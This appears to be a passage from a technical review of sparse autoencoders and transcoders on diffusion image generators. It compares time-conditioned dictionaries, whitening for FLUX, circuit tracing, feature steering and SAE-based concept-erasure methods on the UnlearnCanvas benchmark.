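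ReSAE's encoder needs the complete trajectory, which is a drawback for editing because its feature activations are known only after the image is finished. A user can add a feature to a new image at any step, but can't check during generation whether the feature is already active. Methods that suppress a concept only when its features fire need this check, which the other designs allow.

### ReSAE against step conditioning

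Yeung and colleagues also compared ReSAE with their own version of TIDE's design on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from class labels instead of prompts. The two autoencoders had the same number of parameters. The researchers switched the class label at one of three steps, so guessing the step at random would be right a third of the time.

With the five most informative features, the comparison chosen in advance, ReSAE found the switch in 62 per cent of cases and the TIDE-style autoencoder in 54 per cent. With all features, the figures were 80 and 51 per cent. ReSAE records timing better in this setting, at about equal reconstruction quality.

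A classifier that saw only the total size of the change in the features, not which features had changed, did better still. It was right in 90 per cent of cases with the TIDE-style autoencoder and about 85 per cent with ReSAE. An early switch changes the features more than a late one, so the classifier could infer most of the timing from size alone. When the researchers removed the size, the two designs were equally accurate with five features, but ReSAE was still much more accurate with all of them. The test on Stable Diffusion is better evidence for ReSAE, because removing the size there raised ReSAE's accuracy from 45 to 54 per cent and reduced the plain trajectory's accuracy to about chance.

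### One dictionary for four blocks and fifty steps

SharedSAE, Lei and Yao's design, covers the blocks as well as the steps. This requires two adjustments before the autoencoder chooses its features.

The first deals with differences between blocks. After rescaling a block's update to $\tilde x$, the method adds a correction that is specific to block $b$:

$$A_b(\tilde x) = \tilde x + U_b V_b\, \tilde x$$

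The matrix $V_b$ reduces the 1,280 numbers to 16, and $U_b$ expands them again, so the correction is small and cheap. The other adjustment deals with time. It adds an offset to each feature's score, depending mainly on the step $t$:

$$u = E\big(A_b(\tilde x) - \beta_x\big) + \beta_z + \varphi(t) + \varphi(b, t)$$

Here $E$ is the shared encoder, $\beta_x$ and $\beta_z$ are fixed offsets, and $\varphi(b,t)$ is a further correction for the combination of block and step, which the training loss keeps small. The 20 features with the highest positive scores become active. TIDE shifts the activation vector, while SharedSAE raises the scores of particular features at particular steps, so a SharedSAE feature can become active partly because of the step.

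Lei and Yao trained SharedSAE on images from 10,000 prompts. In their own test on 500 new prompts, it left an average of 40.0 per cent of the variance unexplained across the four blocks, compared with 49.2 per cent for the published one-step autoencoders for SDXL Turbo. SharedSAE has 28.1 million parameters, while four separate autoencoders of the same width have 104.9 million.

The reconstruction result is hard to interpret because SharedSAE ran on 50-step SDXL and the rival method on one-step SDXL Turbo, so the two reconstructed different activations. The one-step autoencoders also did much worse in this comparison than in the measurements Surkov and colleagues published. The table gives the percentage of variance left unexplained, with the last two columns derived from the explained variances reported earlier for 5,120 features.

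| Block | SharedSAE | One-step, measured by Lei and Yao | One-step, k = 10, measured by Surkov and colleagues | One-step, k = 20, measured by Surkov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 40.3 | 55.7 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| mid.0 | 45.5 | 53.3 | 41.2 | 33.5 |
| up.0.0 | 36.4 | 45.8 | 35.8 | 29.4 |
| up.0.1 | 37.9 | 42.0 | 32.9 | 25.8 |

Going by Surkov and colleagues' figures, the one-step autoencoders beat SharedSAE in every block, even with half as many active features. Different prompts or a different way of computing the variance could account for some of the gap. Until someone explains it, the claim that SharedSAE reconstructs better is unreliable. SharedSAE does have a harder task, because it must handle all 50 steps, and the first was the easiest to reconstruct in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Coming within five points of the one-step, $k = 10$ autoencoders in three of the four blocks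 would still be a respectable result for a single dictionary.

Lei and Yao also retrained the model with each adjustment removed in turn. Without the block correction, the feature vectors became more redundant, and the effective number of independent directions fell from 433 to 187. Removing the step offsets changed little. They chose ten features for a concept from one range of steps, chose again from a shifted range, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either. The result was 0.735 with the offsets and 0.720 without them. Together with TIDE's modest gains, this suggests that giving an autoencoder the step helps less than one might expect from how much the activations shift.

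The lists of ten features also depended on the random noise. The overlap between lists from different seeds was 0.525 for SharedSAE and 0.737 for the one-step autoencoders. Lei and Yao think random differences build up over 50 steps, so they average over several seeds when they look for a concept's features. Users of the one-step autoencoders have less need to do this.

Their comparison doesn't include a pooled dictionary for each block, a TIDE-style autoencoder or ReSAE, so it can't show whether sharing features between blocks gives worse results than sharing them only between steps.

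### Time in language-model autoencoders

Researchers have also built time into autoencoders for language models, where time runs from one token to the next. Yeung and colleagues describe two such methods from 2026. Bhalla and colleagues added a loss that encourages features to stay active across neighbouring tokens. Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that the preceding context predicts and a part that is new, and found that the split reveals the boundaries between events in a text.

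TIDE's penalty on changes between neighbouring steps closely resembles the loss that Bhalla and colleagues use for language models, and ReSAE's unpredicted changes resemble the new part in Lubana and colleagues' method. A text can change subject from one sentence to the next, so a penalty on change could blur a real boundary. In an image generator, though, each position is heading toward the same finished picture at every step, so persistence is normal, and copying forward from the previous step already explains more than half of the variation.

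The two language-model methods still produce a separate list of features for every token, which makes sense because each token is a different word with its own content. ReSAE can give a position one list for all steps because the steps are successive versions of the same content. Surkov and colleagues suggested a related idea from language-model research, the crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several layers at once. An autoencoder trained on the plain trajectory is much like a crosscoder with steps in place of layers. Its weakness, as the results of Yeung and colleagues show, is that most of its features act in the first interval.

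Diffusion language models are a closer comparison because they denoise a whole passage over several passes instead of writing one token after another, so they also compute new activations for the same position at every pass. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to these models, which raise the same choice between separate, pooled and step-conditioned dictionaries. The noise is usually different, however. In many of these models a token switches between hidden and visible in a single pass. An image position becomes clearer a little at a time, so its activations change more gradually and are easier to predict from the previous step. Researchers have also applied step conditioning to transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that have been trained on FLUX.

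## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders on FLUX

When Shabalin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1's activations in the usual way, more than 99 per cent of the features died, a problem that had not occurred with the U-Nets. Rescaling the activations fixed most of the problem, and the resulting features can steer images, although only under fairly narrow conditions. *DifFRACT* instead used transcoders, which also make it possible to trace how features in one layer lead to features in a later one.

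### Why almost every feature died

Shabalin and colleagues trained on the running sum of the blocks' updates, not on the update of a single block. Their first autoencoders explained more than 60 per cent of the variance, which looked adequate, but fewer than 1,000 features were alive. Adding an auxiliary loss for dead features made no difference. The live features seemed interpretable, so neither the explained variance nor inspecting the best features would have revealed how few were alive.

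The activation vectors have 3,072 entries, but most of their variance lies along a few dozen directions. The researchers say an imbalance this large would be unusual in a text model.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Over many images, the first has a standard deviation of 100 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring the first neuron's variation adds 10,000 to the average squared error, while ignoring the second's adds 1. Training therefore devotes the autoencoder's features to describing the first neuron ever more precisely. A feature for something that shows up only in the second neuron barely reduces the loss and rarely gets one of the $k$ highest scores, so it dies.

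The directions with the most variance coincide with individual neurons, which the researchers find puzzling. They guess that these neurons might encode CLIP embeddings, the noise in the input or the position of each token.

### Whitening, step by step

The remedy is to give every direction the same variance before the autoencoder sees the data. For an activation vector $x_0$, the method works as follows:

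1. Rotate the vector, $x_1 = W x_0$. The rows of $W$ are the principal components, computed from the first few batches of data, so the entries of $x_1$ are uncorrelated.
2. Divide each entry by its standard deviation over the data, $x_2 = x_1 / \sigma(x_1)$.
3. Subtract the mean, $x_3 = x_2 - \mu(x_2)$, and train the autoencoder on $x_3$.

Suppose two entries of $x_1$ are 250 and 3, with means of 200 and 2 and standard deviations of 100 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviations gives 2.5 and 3, while subtracting the means before dividing gives 0.5 and 1. The second entry is now larger than the first because it is more standard deviations from its mean.

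To use a reconstruction $y$ inside FLUX, one reverses the steps, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry:

$$y^* = W^\top\big(\sigma(x_1) \odot (y + \mu(x_2))\big)$$

The formula in the paper instead adds $\mu(x_2)$ after the multiplication. In the example, this would turn 0.5 into 52 rather than 250, so the formula is probably a misprint.

A feature vector $f$ learned on whitened data corresponds to $W^\top(\sigma(x_1) \odot f)$ in FLUX's own activations, so its length there depends on its direction. In the example, a vector of length 1 has length 100 in FLUX's activations if it points along the first direction, but still has length 1 if it points along the second. This makes steering strengths hard to compare with those from an autoencoder trained without whitening.

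With whitening, fewer than 30 per cent of the features died, a large improvement, though SDXL Turbo's autoencoders had no dead features. Shabalin and colleagues also tried standardising each neuron without the rotation, which worked about as well. One would expect this if most of the variance lies along individual neurons, since the rotation would then change little.

The method gives a direction that contains only noise the same weight as one that affects the image, so some of the new features may describe variation that FLUX barely uses.

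### Two autoencoders for the same layer

Shabalin and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders for layer 18 of the double-stream blocks, which is the last of the 19 because the count starts at zero. Surkov and colleagues trained one for the same layer, as a smaller experiment alongside their work on SDXL Turbo.

Shabalin and colleagues chose layer 18 because it is the halfway point of the model by number of parameters. (The 19 double-stream blocks have separate image and text weights, so they hold about as many parameters as the 38 single-stream blocks.) Surkov and colleagues chose it because its activations have larger norms than those of other layers. Their exploratory tests, which included removing layers, copying activations from one run into another, and plain activation steering, also suggested that layer 18 has a high impact.

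| | Shabalin and colleagues | Surkov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | running sum, whitened | update (output minus input) |
| Generator | schnell, one step | schnell, one step |
| Grid of image tokens | 16 × 16 | 64 × 64 |
| Training vectors | 30 million | about 410 million |
| Features | 64,000 in the interpretability test | 12,288 |
| k | 64 in the interpretability test | 20 |

Surkov and colleagues generated images from 1 million prompts and kept a random tenth of the positions in each, or 410 vectors per image. Shabalin and colleagues used 30 million vectors, which would come from about 117,000 images if they kept every position. They worked with small images (256 × 256 pixels) because their computing resources were limited. FLUX and its main text encoder alone take up 48 GB of memory.

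Both autoencoders were trained only on image-token activations from the step that starts from pure noise, so they can't show which features the text stream uses or how FLUX's features change over several steps.

### Whether training on updates avoids the problem

Surkov and colleagues otherwise used their SDXL Turbo settings, which don't include whitening, and still found features that visibly change FLUX's images. Training on the block's update, which is its output minus its input, may have helped, because the subtraction removes any large values that a few neurons already had when the block began.

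This is a conjecture, because neither group trained on both kinds of activation with the same settings. Some measurements are evidence against it. *DifFRACT* reports the size of the MLP outputs in the first 16 double-stream blocks, which are part of those blocks' updates. Their root mean square is between 0.43 and 5.61, depending on the block, stream and step, but the largest entries reach about 1,500, so the blocks themselves write extreme values. However, a few extreme values don't prove that the variance as a whole lies in a few directions, and the measurements don't cover layer 18.

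A handful of working features also can't show how many others died. Testing this would require training two autoencoders on layer 18, one on the running sum and one on the update, without whitening either, and counting the dead features in each.

### Steering works when the prompt already fits

Shabalin and colleagues steered FLUX by adding a feature vector to the activations of layer 18 inside a rectangle of the image. The effect often matched the pictures that activate the feature, but only if the prompt was related to the feature. For example, a feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

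The researchers suggest that features in later layers have little effect unless they relate to what the earlier layers have already built. The up.0.0 features in SDXL Turbo seem to be similarly limited, since they need a suitable context to work.

The researchers generated images in seven steps and steered only the first five, because steering at every step caused noticeable artifacts. Subtracting a feature worked in some cases, but it could remove only small details and needed much more complex prompts than adding one did.

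Surkov and colleagues instead edited FLUX by multiplying the feature vector by a strength and adding it to the output of every layer from layer 18 on. If this includes all the single-stream blocks, it makes 39 additions. At strength 2, the running sum would end up containing 78 times the feature vector, unless later blocks remove some of it. Repeating the addition also restores the feature whenever a later block weakens it, which may be why they describe the results as high-quality.

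Their features also worked on four-step schnell and 25-step FLUX.1 dev, although the training data came from one-step schnell. Both groups present only example images without scores, so readers can't tell from this evidence how often steering fails or whether 39 additions work better than one large one.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. It can't easily show how a feature in layer 6 leads to a feature in layer 12, because the path between them runs through several MLPs, and an MLP's effect on any one feature depends on the rest of its input.

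A transcoder gets around this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, using the same parts as a sparse autoencoder. Researchers had already used transcoders to trace circuits, or chains of causally linked features, in language models. *DifFRACT* extends this method to image transformers with joint attention.

Like the autoencoders that Huang and colleagues trained on PixArt-α, the transcoder first scales and shifts its input $x$ according to the denoising step. From the result, $x_{\text{mod}}$, it computes

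$$s = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{mod}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\frac{\|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat y\|^2}{\text{variance of the MLP's output}} + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

The activation penalty replaces the TopK rule, so a detailed patch can have more active features than a blank one. Dividing by the variance lets the same $\lambda$ work for blocks whose outputs differ greatly in size.

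The researchers trained one transcoder for each of the two streams in double-stream blocks 0 to 15, 32 in total. Each has 49,152 features and about 304 million parameters. Together they have about 9.7 billion parameters, compared with 12 billion in FLUX itself. The training data came from running schnell for four steps on 65,536 prompts that people had written for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Training six transcoders took about ten hours on one graphics card.

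### How faithful the transcoders are

The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders of the same design on the MLP outputs at layers 6, 12 and 18. In both streams, the transcoders had a similar or slightly lower error for the same number of active features, so gaining the ability to trace circuits didn't reduce accuracy.

Conditioning the transcoders on the denoising step made no real difference in the image stream but mattered a lot in the text stream. Without it, the text stream's error at layer 6 roughly doubled, and the transcoder at layer 12 needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features to reach a similar error.

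The researchers then replaced all 32 MLPs at once and generated images from 512 prompts. They trained new transcoders for FLUX.1 dev and for Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, a transformer with 24 joint-attention blocks, and repeated the experiment on each. The table gives the share of variance the transcoders leave unexplained, the number of active image features, and the cosine similarity between the final image latents with and without the replacement.

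| Model | Unexplained, image stream | Unexplained, text stream | Active image features | Similarity of final latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 4–30% | 0.1–1.1% | 82–605 | 0.78 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 4–23% | 0.1–2.9% | 137–584 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 1.3–6.2% | 0.2–3.7% | 867–2,986 | 0.92 |

On schnell, the images kept their composition and object positions but differed in fine details. The similarity of 0.78 is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the similarity after replacing each MLP with its average output. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scores best partly because its transcoders use many more features at once, up to an eighth of the dictionary. The low errors in the text stream may also make the transcoders look more accurate than they are, because FLUX pads every prompt to 512 tokens and most of the text vectors come from the padding.

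### Tracing a circuit

A circuit graph explains why one feature fires at one position during one denoising step. The calculation starts by running FLUX once and recording everything. It then holds the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers at their recorded values, and replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus the recorded error. On that one input, the new model gives the same output as FLUX apart from rounding. The score of the target feature before the ReLU, $h^*$, is now a plain sum:

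$$h^* = b + \sum_{\text{sources}} A$$

Here $b$ collects the constant terms. The sources are the active features in earlier layers, the transcoders' errors, and the original input. A source feature with activation $s$ and feature vector $f$ contributes

$$A = s \cdot (g \odot \text{gate})^\top f$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $h^*$ with respect to the running sum just after the source's block, and the gate is the factor by which FLUX scales the MLP's output.

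As an example with invented numbers, suppose the target is a feature for cat eyes, with a score of 10 and a constant of 1. A text feature for "cat" has an activation of 5, and each unit of activation adds 0.8 to the score, so it contributes 4. An image feature for fur contributes 3, and a text feature for "dog" contributes −1, which means it lowers the target's score. The contributions must add up to 9, the score minus the constant, so the remaining 3 must come from the errors and the input.

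The method repeats the calculation for the most influential sources, then for their sources, up to 1,000 times, which takes about 40 minutes per graph. It then merges the same feature at different positions and removes the weakest contributions. For image features, this reduces a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to 310.

The graphs are less complete for images than for text. Across 86 test graphs, features explain 84 per cent of a text feature's score but only 46 per cent of an image feature's. Errors account for another 30 per cent in the image graphs. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to a particular place, because the attention weights are held fixed.

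To check the graphs, the researchers switched off one feature at a time in the original FLUX and measured how the other features changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. A similar test on a language model had given 0.72.

### Testing the circuits on images

*DifFRACT* tests its circuits by multiplying a feature's activation by a number $\alpha$ and generating the image again. "Suppressing" a feature with $\alpha = -30$ turns an activation of 5 into −150, which is much further past zero than the sloth edits went. Annotators compared the edited and original images without knowing which edit had been made, and labelled 4,099 images in total.

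In graphs for 20 image features, text sources make up 89.9 per cent of all contributions at the first of four steps and 5.4 per cent at the last. This suggests that editing text features should work only early on. In a test of this, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat in 72 per cent of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it in 36 attempts.

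FLUX.1 dev showed almost the same shift from text to image. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, the image stream's share was only 64 per cent at the last noise level the researchers checked. This doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt can change the picture for longer, since Sammani and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 settles most concepts early.

The graphs are most useful for finding features that one would miss by checking which features fire on a word. In the graph for a baseball bat, some text features fire on "batter", "hand" and "glove" instead of the bat itself. Suppressing these context features left a plain stick in 87.5 per cent of images, according to the annotators, whereas suppressing the features for the bat more often replaced it with something else, such as a ball. A vision-language model classified only 37.5 per cent of the same images as showing a plain stick, because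 it still labelled many of the sticks as baseball bats. The contrast between the two kinds of feature appeared in both sets of judgments, but its size differed.

In another example, a text feature that fires on the word "dog" contributes negatively to image features for cats. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. Suppressing them together with that text feature turned the dog into a cat in 36 per cent of images. The combined edit also used a weaker setting for the dog features, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

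The best-controlled test is about colour. FLUX tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white ones. The researchers suppressed an image feature for red and three text features, and compared four ways of choosing the text features. They used eight prompts with 30 random seeds each and set $\alpha$ to −80.

| How the three text features were chosen | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
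|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Largest difference from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Fire together with the red feature | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Taken from the circuit graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

The graph scores 5.4 points higher than features that fire together with the red feature, but the difference is not statistically significant. Using the graph destroyed fewer objects by the single annotator's ratings, but the difference was much smaller by the vision-language model's ratings. On schnell, co-activation, a simple statistic that can be computed for any sparse autoencoder, therefore works nearly as well as a graph that takes 40 minutes to build.

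The advantage was clearer on FLUX.1 dev. Among images that had the wrong colour to begin with, the graph's features fixed the colour in 82 per cent and destroyed the object in 7 per cent, while features that fire together fixed 63 per cent and destroyed 31 per cent. The graph's features also did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, but they destroyed a third of the objects. Only the vision-language model judged these two comparisons.

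The circuits also show where FLUX fails to use information it has. For the prompt "a room without a cat", text features for emptiness are active, but when they were amplified the cat was absent from only 12.5 per cent of images, compared with 8.75 per cent without the edit. Suppressing the text features for the cat removed it every time. Number features also control the count only loosely. On prompts asking for five objects, FLUX drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, and amplifying those for "seven" raised it to 8.05.

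The researchers found these case studies in an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. They kept graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the edit worked. This limits selection bias but doesn't make the cases typical.

### Whether FLUX has composition, detail and style layers

None of these three studies shows a division of work in FLUX like the one proposed for the U-Net. The closest evidence is *DifFRACT*'s comparison of transcoder features at three layers.

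| Layer | Image features | Text features |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | vertical edges, thin cables, red areas, pure white areas | phrases such as "crochet teddy bear", actions such as taking a photo |
| 12 | bicycles, cat eyes, hands holding things, reflections, shadows | personal names, quantities |
| 18 | floors and table tops, the right-hand outline of the main object, tiled bathrooms, cityscapes | mostly the end-of-text marker or the first word |

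The researchers interpret this as a hierarchy from simple to abstract. They suggest that by layer 18 the image stream has already received the necessary information from the text, so the text stream no longer has to represent words.

The table lists what features fire on, whereas the roles of the U-Net blocks come mainly from experiments that removed blocks. The table-top feature at layer 18 may therefore only register a layout that earlier layers determined. If the table did show the layers' roles, their order would be nearly the reverse of the U-Net's, where composition comes first and colour and texture last.

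The selection also includes only 256 of each transcoder's 49,152 features, and the scoring rule favours features with sharp peaks. The layers are all from the double-stream part of FLUX, so a layer for colour or style could still exist among the 38 single-stream blocks.

Other findings suggest that layout and style are spread over several layers. A watercolour feature at layer 11 draws on image features at layers 8, 9 and 10, including ones for steam and bright mixed colours, and on text features at layers 6 and 7 for haze and pastel shades. Position seems to come from the text stream, which has features at around layer 7 that fire on "left" and "right". Editing a pair of them moved a red object to the other side of the picture in 85 per cent of images. The researchers found no clear features for position in the image stream.

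Surkov and colleagues removed FLUX layers one by one in exploratory tests, but they report only that layer 18 has a high impact, not what it contributes. Comparing the images after removing each of the 57 blocks, as they did for SDXL Turbo's 11, would most directly show whether FLUX has specialised layers.

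## Removing concepts with features, and why steering damages images

Developers often want an image generator that can't produce certain content, such as nudity or the style of a living artist. Retraining the model on cleaned data is too expensive, so most concept-erasure methods fine-tune its weights. A lighter option is to use a sparse autoencoder to find the features for the concept and suppress them whenever they fire. On benchmarks this removes styles very well and objects fairly well. But the suppression usually has to be strong, and in one set of tests it damaged about half of the images.

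### How SAeUron suppresses a concept

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) switched off the cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 one at a time. Objects degraded most without up.1.1, and style almost disappeared without up.1.2. These names don't match the SDXL blocks because the two U-Nets differ. They then trained one autoencoder on each of these two blocks, using activations from all 50 denoising steps. Each autoencoder has 20,480 features, of which 32 are active per position on average, and explains about 80 per cent of the variance.

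To find the features for a concept $c$, they score each feature by its share of the total activation with the concept minus its share without it, which is nearly the same score as RIEBench's. They average over many images instead of comparing one pair, and score the features separately at each denoising step. Only the highest-scoring features count as the concept's features. For styles that is one feature at each step, and for objects it is 1.9 on average.

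During generation, the method does the following at every position and every step:

1. Encode the activation vector into feature activations.
2. Check whether each of the concept's features is more active than its average $\mu_i$ over all the validation images.
3. If it is, replace its activation $s_i$ with $\gamma\,\mu_i(\text{with } c)\,s_i$, where $\gamma$ is a negative number and $\mu_i(\text{with } c)$ is the feature's average over the images that contain the concept.
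4. Decode, add back the part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and pass the result to the next block.

Here is one position with invented numbers, using the toy features from the first section. Suppose the concept is cats and the average activations at some step are as follows:

| Feature | Images with cats | Images without cats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
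| red | 1 | 2 | −0.25 |
| shadow | 1 | 2 | −0.25 |

Fur has the highest score, so it is the cat feature. If half of the validation images contain cats, its overall average is 1. At our position the vector is (9, 18, 11, 4), or 15 × fur + 10 × red + 5 × shadow. The fur activation of 15 is above 1, so the method replaces it with $\gamma \times 2 \times 15$. The result depends heavily on $\gamma$:

| Edit | Fur activation | Decoded vector | Length |
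|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | (9, 18, 11, 4) | 23 |
| fur set to zero | 0 | (0, 6, 11, 4) | 13 |
| $\gamma = -1$ | −30 | (−18, −18, 11, 4) | 28 |
| $\gamma = -5$ | −150 | (−90, −114, 11, 4) | 146 |
| $\gamma = -30$ | −900 | (−540, −714, 11, 4) | 895 |

As in the sloth edits, a negative $\gamma$ not only removes fur but also adds its opposite to the picture. Cywiński and Deja used $\gamma = -1$ for every style but tuned it separately for each object, arriving at values from −1 to −30.

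They don't say why objects need such strong suppression. The cause is probably the same as for the failed deletions on RIEBench, where the prompt still reached the rest of the network.

### The UnlearnCanvas benchmark

Most of the evidence on erasure with features comes from UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. It includes a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on these objects and styles, and classifiers that recognise them. The test prompts ask for an image of a given object in a given style. If the task is to remove cats, the three measures are:

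- **Unlearning accuracy:** the share of images from cat prompts in which the classifier does not recognise a cat.
- **In-domain retain accuracy:** the share of images of the other objects that it still recognises correctly.
- **Cross-domain retain accuracy:** the share of images whose style it still recognises.

Papers usually report the average of the three. An unedited model would score about 67, because it keeps every concept, including the one meant to be removed. Unlearning accuracy also counts any image that the classifier fails to recognise as a success, so a grey smear scores as well as a clean picture without a cat.

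The table gives, in per cent, the results that Cywiński and Deja first reported, next to those of two methods that change the model's weights. ESD fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept. SalUn finds the weights that matter most for the concept and updates only those.

| Method | Task | Unlearning | In-domain | Cross-domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | styles | 96.76 | 98.70 | 98.10 | 97.85 |
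| SalUn | styles | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 90.57 |
| ESD | styles | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 91.17 |
| SAeUron | objects | 84.23 | 90.05 | 76.78 | 83.69 |
| SalUn | objects | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.28 |
| ESD | objects | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 64.05 |

SAeUron had the best average on styles. On objects it came second of ten methods, but more than ten points behind SalUn, mainly because removing an object often spoiled the style as well.

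The autoencoder needs no labels during training, so in principle it can remove concepts that nobody planned for. Cywiński and Deja tested this by training on only half the styles. Unlearning accuracy was 99.8 per cent for the styles in the training data and 51.0 per cent for the others. The features generalise to some extent, but a user who wants to remove something new can't rely on them.

### One labelled feature per concept

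Unsupervised training does not require an autoencoder to give each object exactly one feature. The autoencoder may split "flowers" across several features, so that suppressing one leaves the others active, or it may use the same feature for dogs and cats, so that removing one animal degrades how the model draws the other. Two methods from 2026 address these problems by adding labels taken from the prompts that produced the training images.

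Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, start from a trained autoencoder and assign each of the 70 objects and styles to the feature with the highest score for it. They then continue training with an extra loss. For every concept $c$ present in an image, the loss adds

$$-\log \sigma(v_c)$$

where $v_c$ is the encoder's raw score for the assigned feature and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A raw score of 0 costs 0.69 and a raw score of 3 costs only 0.05, so training pushes the assigned feature to fire strongly whenever its concept is present. Another term discourages object features from firing in step with style features.

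The method does concentrate concepts. The best feature for flowers scored 0.017 before this training and 0.040 after it. The multipliers could be weaker too, averaging −6.6, compared with −21.3 in a rerun of SAeUron. With one feature per concept, a user only needs to try seven multipliers, whereas the full search for SAeUron covers 210 combinations of multiplier and number of features.

In object removal, SAEmnesia reached 94.65 per cent unlearning accuracy, with retain accuracy of 91.39 per cent in-domain and 88.48 per cent cross-domain. After it removed nine objects one after another, its unlearning accuracy was still 92.4 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for SAeUron. But retain accuracy was then only 60.9 per cent for SAEmnesia and 48.4 per cent for SAeUron, so neither method can remove a long list of objects without much damage to other concepts.

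Even with the labels, dogs and cats still shared their most active feature at 10 denoising steps in Cassano and colleagues' main model, the same number as in SAeUron. The extra loss separates objects from styles but not one object from another. Nudity was also too broad for one feature. On the I2P prompts, the unmodified model's images had 743 detections of exposed body parts. Suppressing one feature reduced this to 47, and suppressing two reduced it to 9, but with a multiplier of −600. SAeUron, which suppresses 205 features for this task, reduced it to 18.

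### Pushing concepts apart

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, let a concept keep several features but train the autoencoder so that different concepts use different ones. They call the method SAEParate. For each image and denoising step, it averages the feature scores over the picture, giving more weight to positions that attend to the concept's name in the prompt. It then scales the result to length 1. The training loss compares these lists in pairs. For image $i$ and another image $j$ of the same concept, it adds

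$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.07$$

where $u_i$ is the list for image $i$, and the sum runs over all the other images in the batch. Suppose a cat image has a similarity of 0.9 to another cat image and 0.8 to a dog image, and the batch contains nothing else. The loss is 0.21. If training lowers the similarity to the dog to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.003. The encoder also gets an additional layer, because a single layer proved too limited to separate the concepts.

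This separation makes reconstruction less accurate. In a test on a smaller training set, the share of unexplained variance rose from 17.2 to 21.7 per cent, but the features that the method selects for different objects no longer overlapped. On object removal, SAEParate scored 95.20, 95.91 and 94.26 per cent on the three measures.

Its biggest advantage is on a harder task, in which the model must stop generating one combination of subject and style, such as dogs in a cartoon style, but still generate dogs in other styles and other subjects in that style. The benchmark has 50 such pairs and scores each method on removal and on three kinds of retention.

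| Method | Unlearning accuracy (%) | Average of the four measures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.00 | 56.93 |
| SAEmnesia, adapted by Kim and colleagues | 81.00 | 51.59 |
| SalUn | 42.21 | 65.72 |
| SAEParate | 94.11 | 94.52 |

The comparison gives SAEParate one advantage. Its training for this task treats the 50 pairs that the test removes as targets and fills at least a fifth of every batch with them, while SAeUron's training uses no labels. The result shows that an autoencoder can keep closely related concepts apart if someone specifies them before training, which is realistic for a known list of forbidden content but not for a removal request that arrives later.

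### Which SAeUron the rivals beat

The gains of both supervised methods depend on what one takes as SAeUron's performance on objects, and the figures vary a lot.

| Source of the SAeUron figures | Unlearning | In-domain | Cross-domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja, first version | 84.23 | 90.05 | 76.78 | 83.69 |
| Published version, as quoted by Kim and colleagues | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
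| Retrained by Kim and colleagues | 77.35 | 95.68 | 95.20 | 89.41 |
| Rerun for the *SAEmnesia* paper | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |

Results with better removal have worse retention, as one would expect from different choices of multiplier. *SAEmnesia* reran SAeUron with an average multiplier of about −21, compared with about −12 in the first version of SAeUron. SAEmnesia leads the rerun by 9.2 points but leads SAeUron's published figures by only about 1.5 points. SAEParate leads the published figures by about five points.

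### What a strong multiplier does to the activations

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) criticises the whole approach, including SAEmnesia, which some of the same researchers had developed. The paper compares the distributions of activations before and after steering with SAeUron, SAEmnesia, the published SDXL Turbo autoencoder, and G-SAE, an autoencoder with labelled features that the team adapted from language models.

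With each method's median multiplier, between 19 and 84 per cent of the activation values fell outside the range that the unedited model produces. Steering also lengthened the vectors, from around 100 to as much as 1,000. In the toy table above, a multiplier of −30 similarly lengthens a vector from 23 to 895.

The sparse autoencoder's design helps explain this. Feature activations can't be negative, so in training the decoder only adds positive amounts of each feature vector. Decoding −900 × fur therefore produces an output that the decoder never produced in training and that the layers after it have never received. Cassano and colleagues cite a related finding by Mayne and colleagues that useful steering in language models needs negative amounts of a feature, which autoencoders can't represent.

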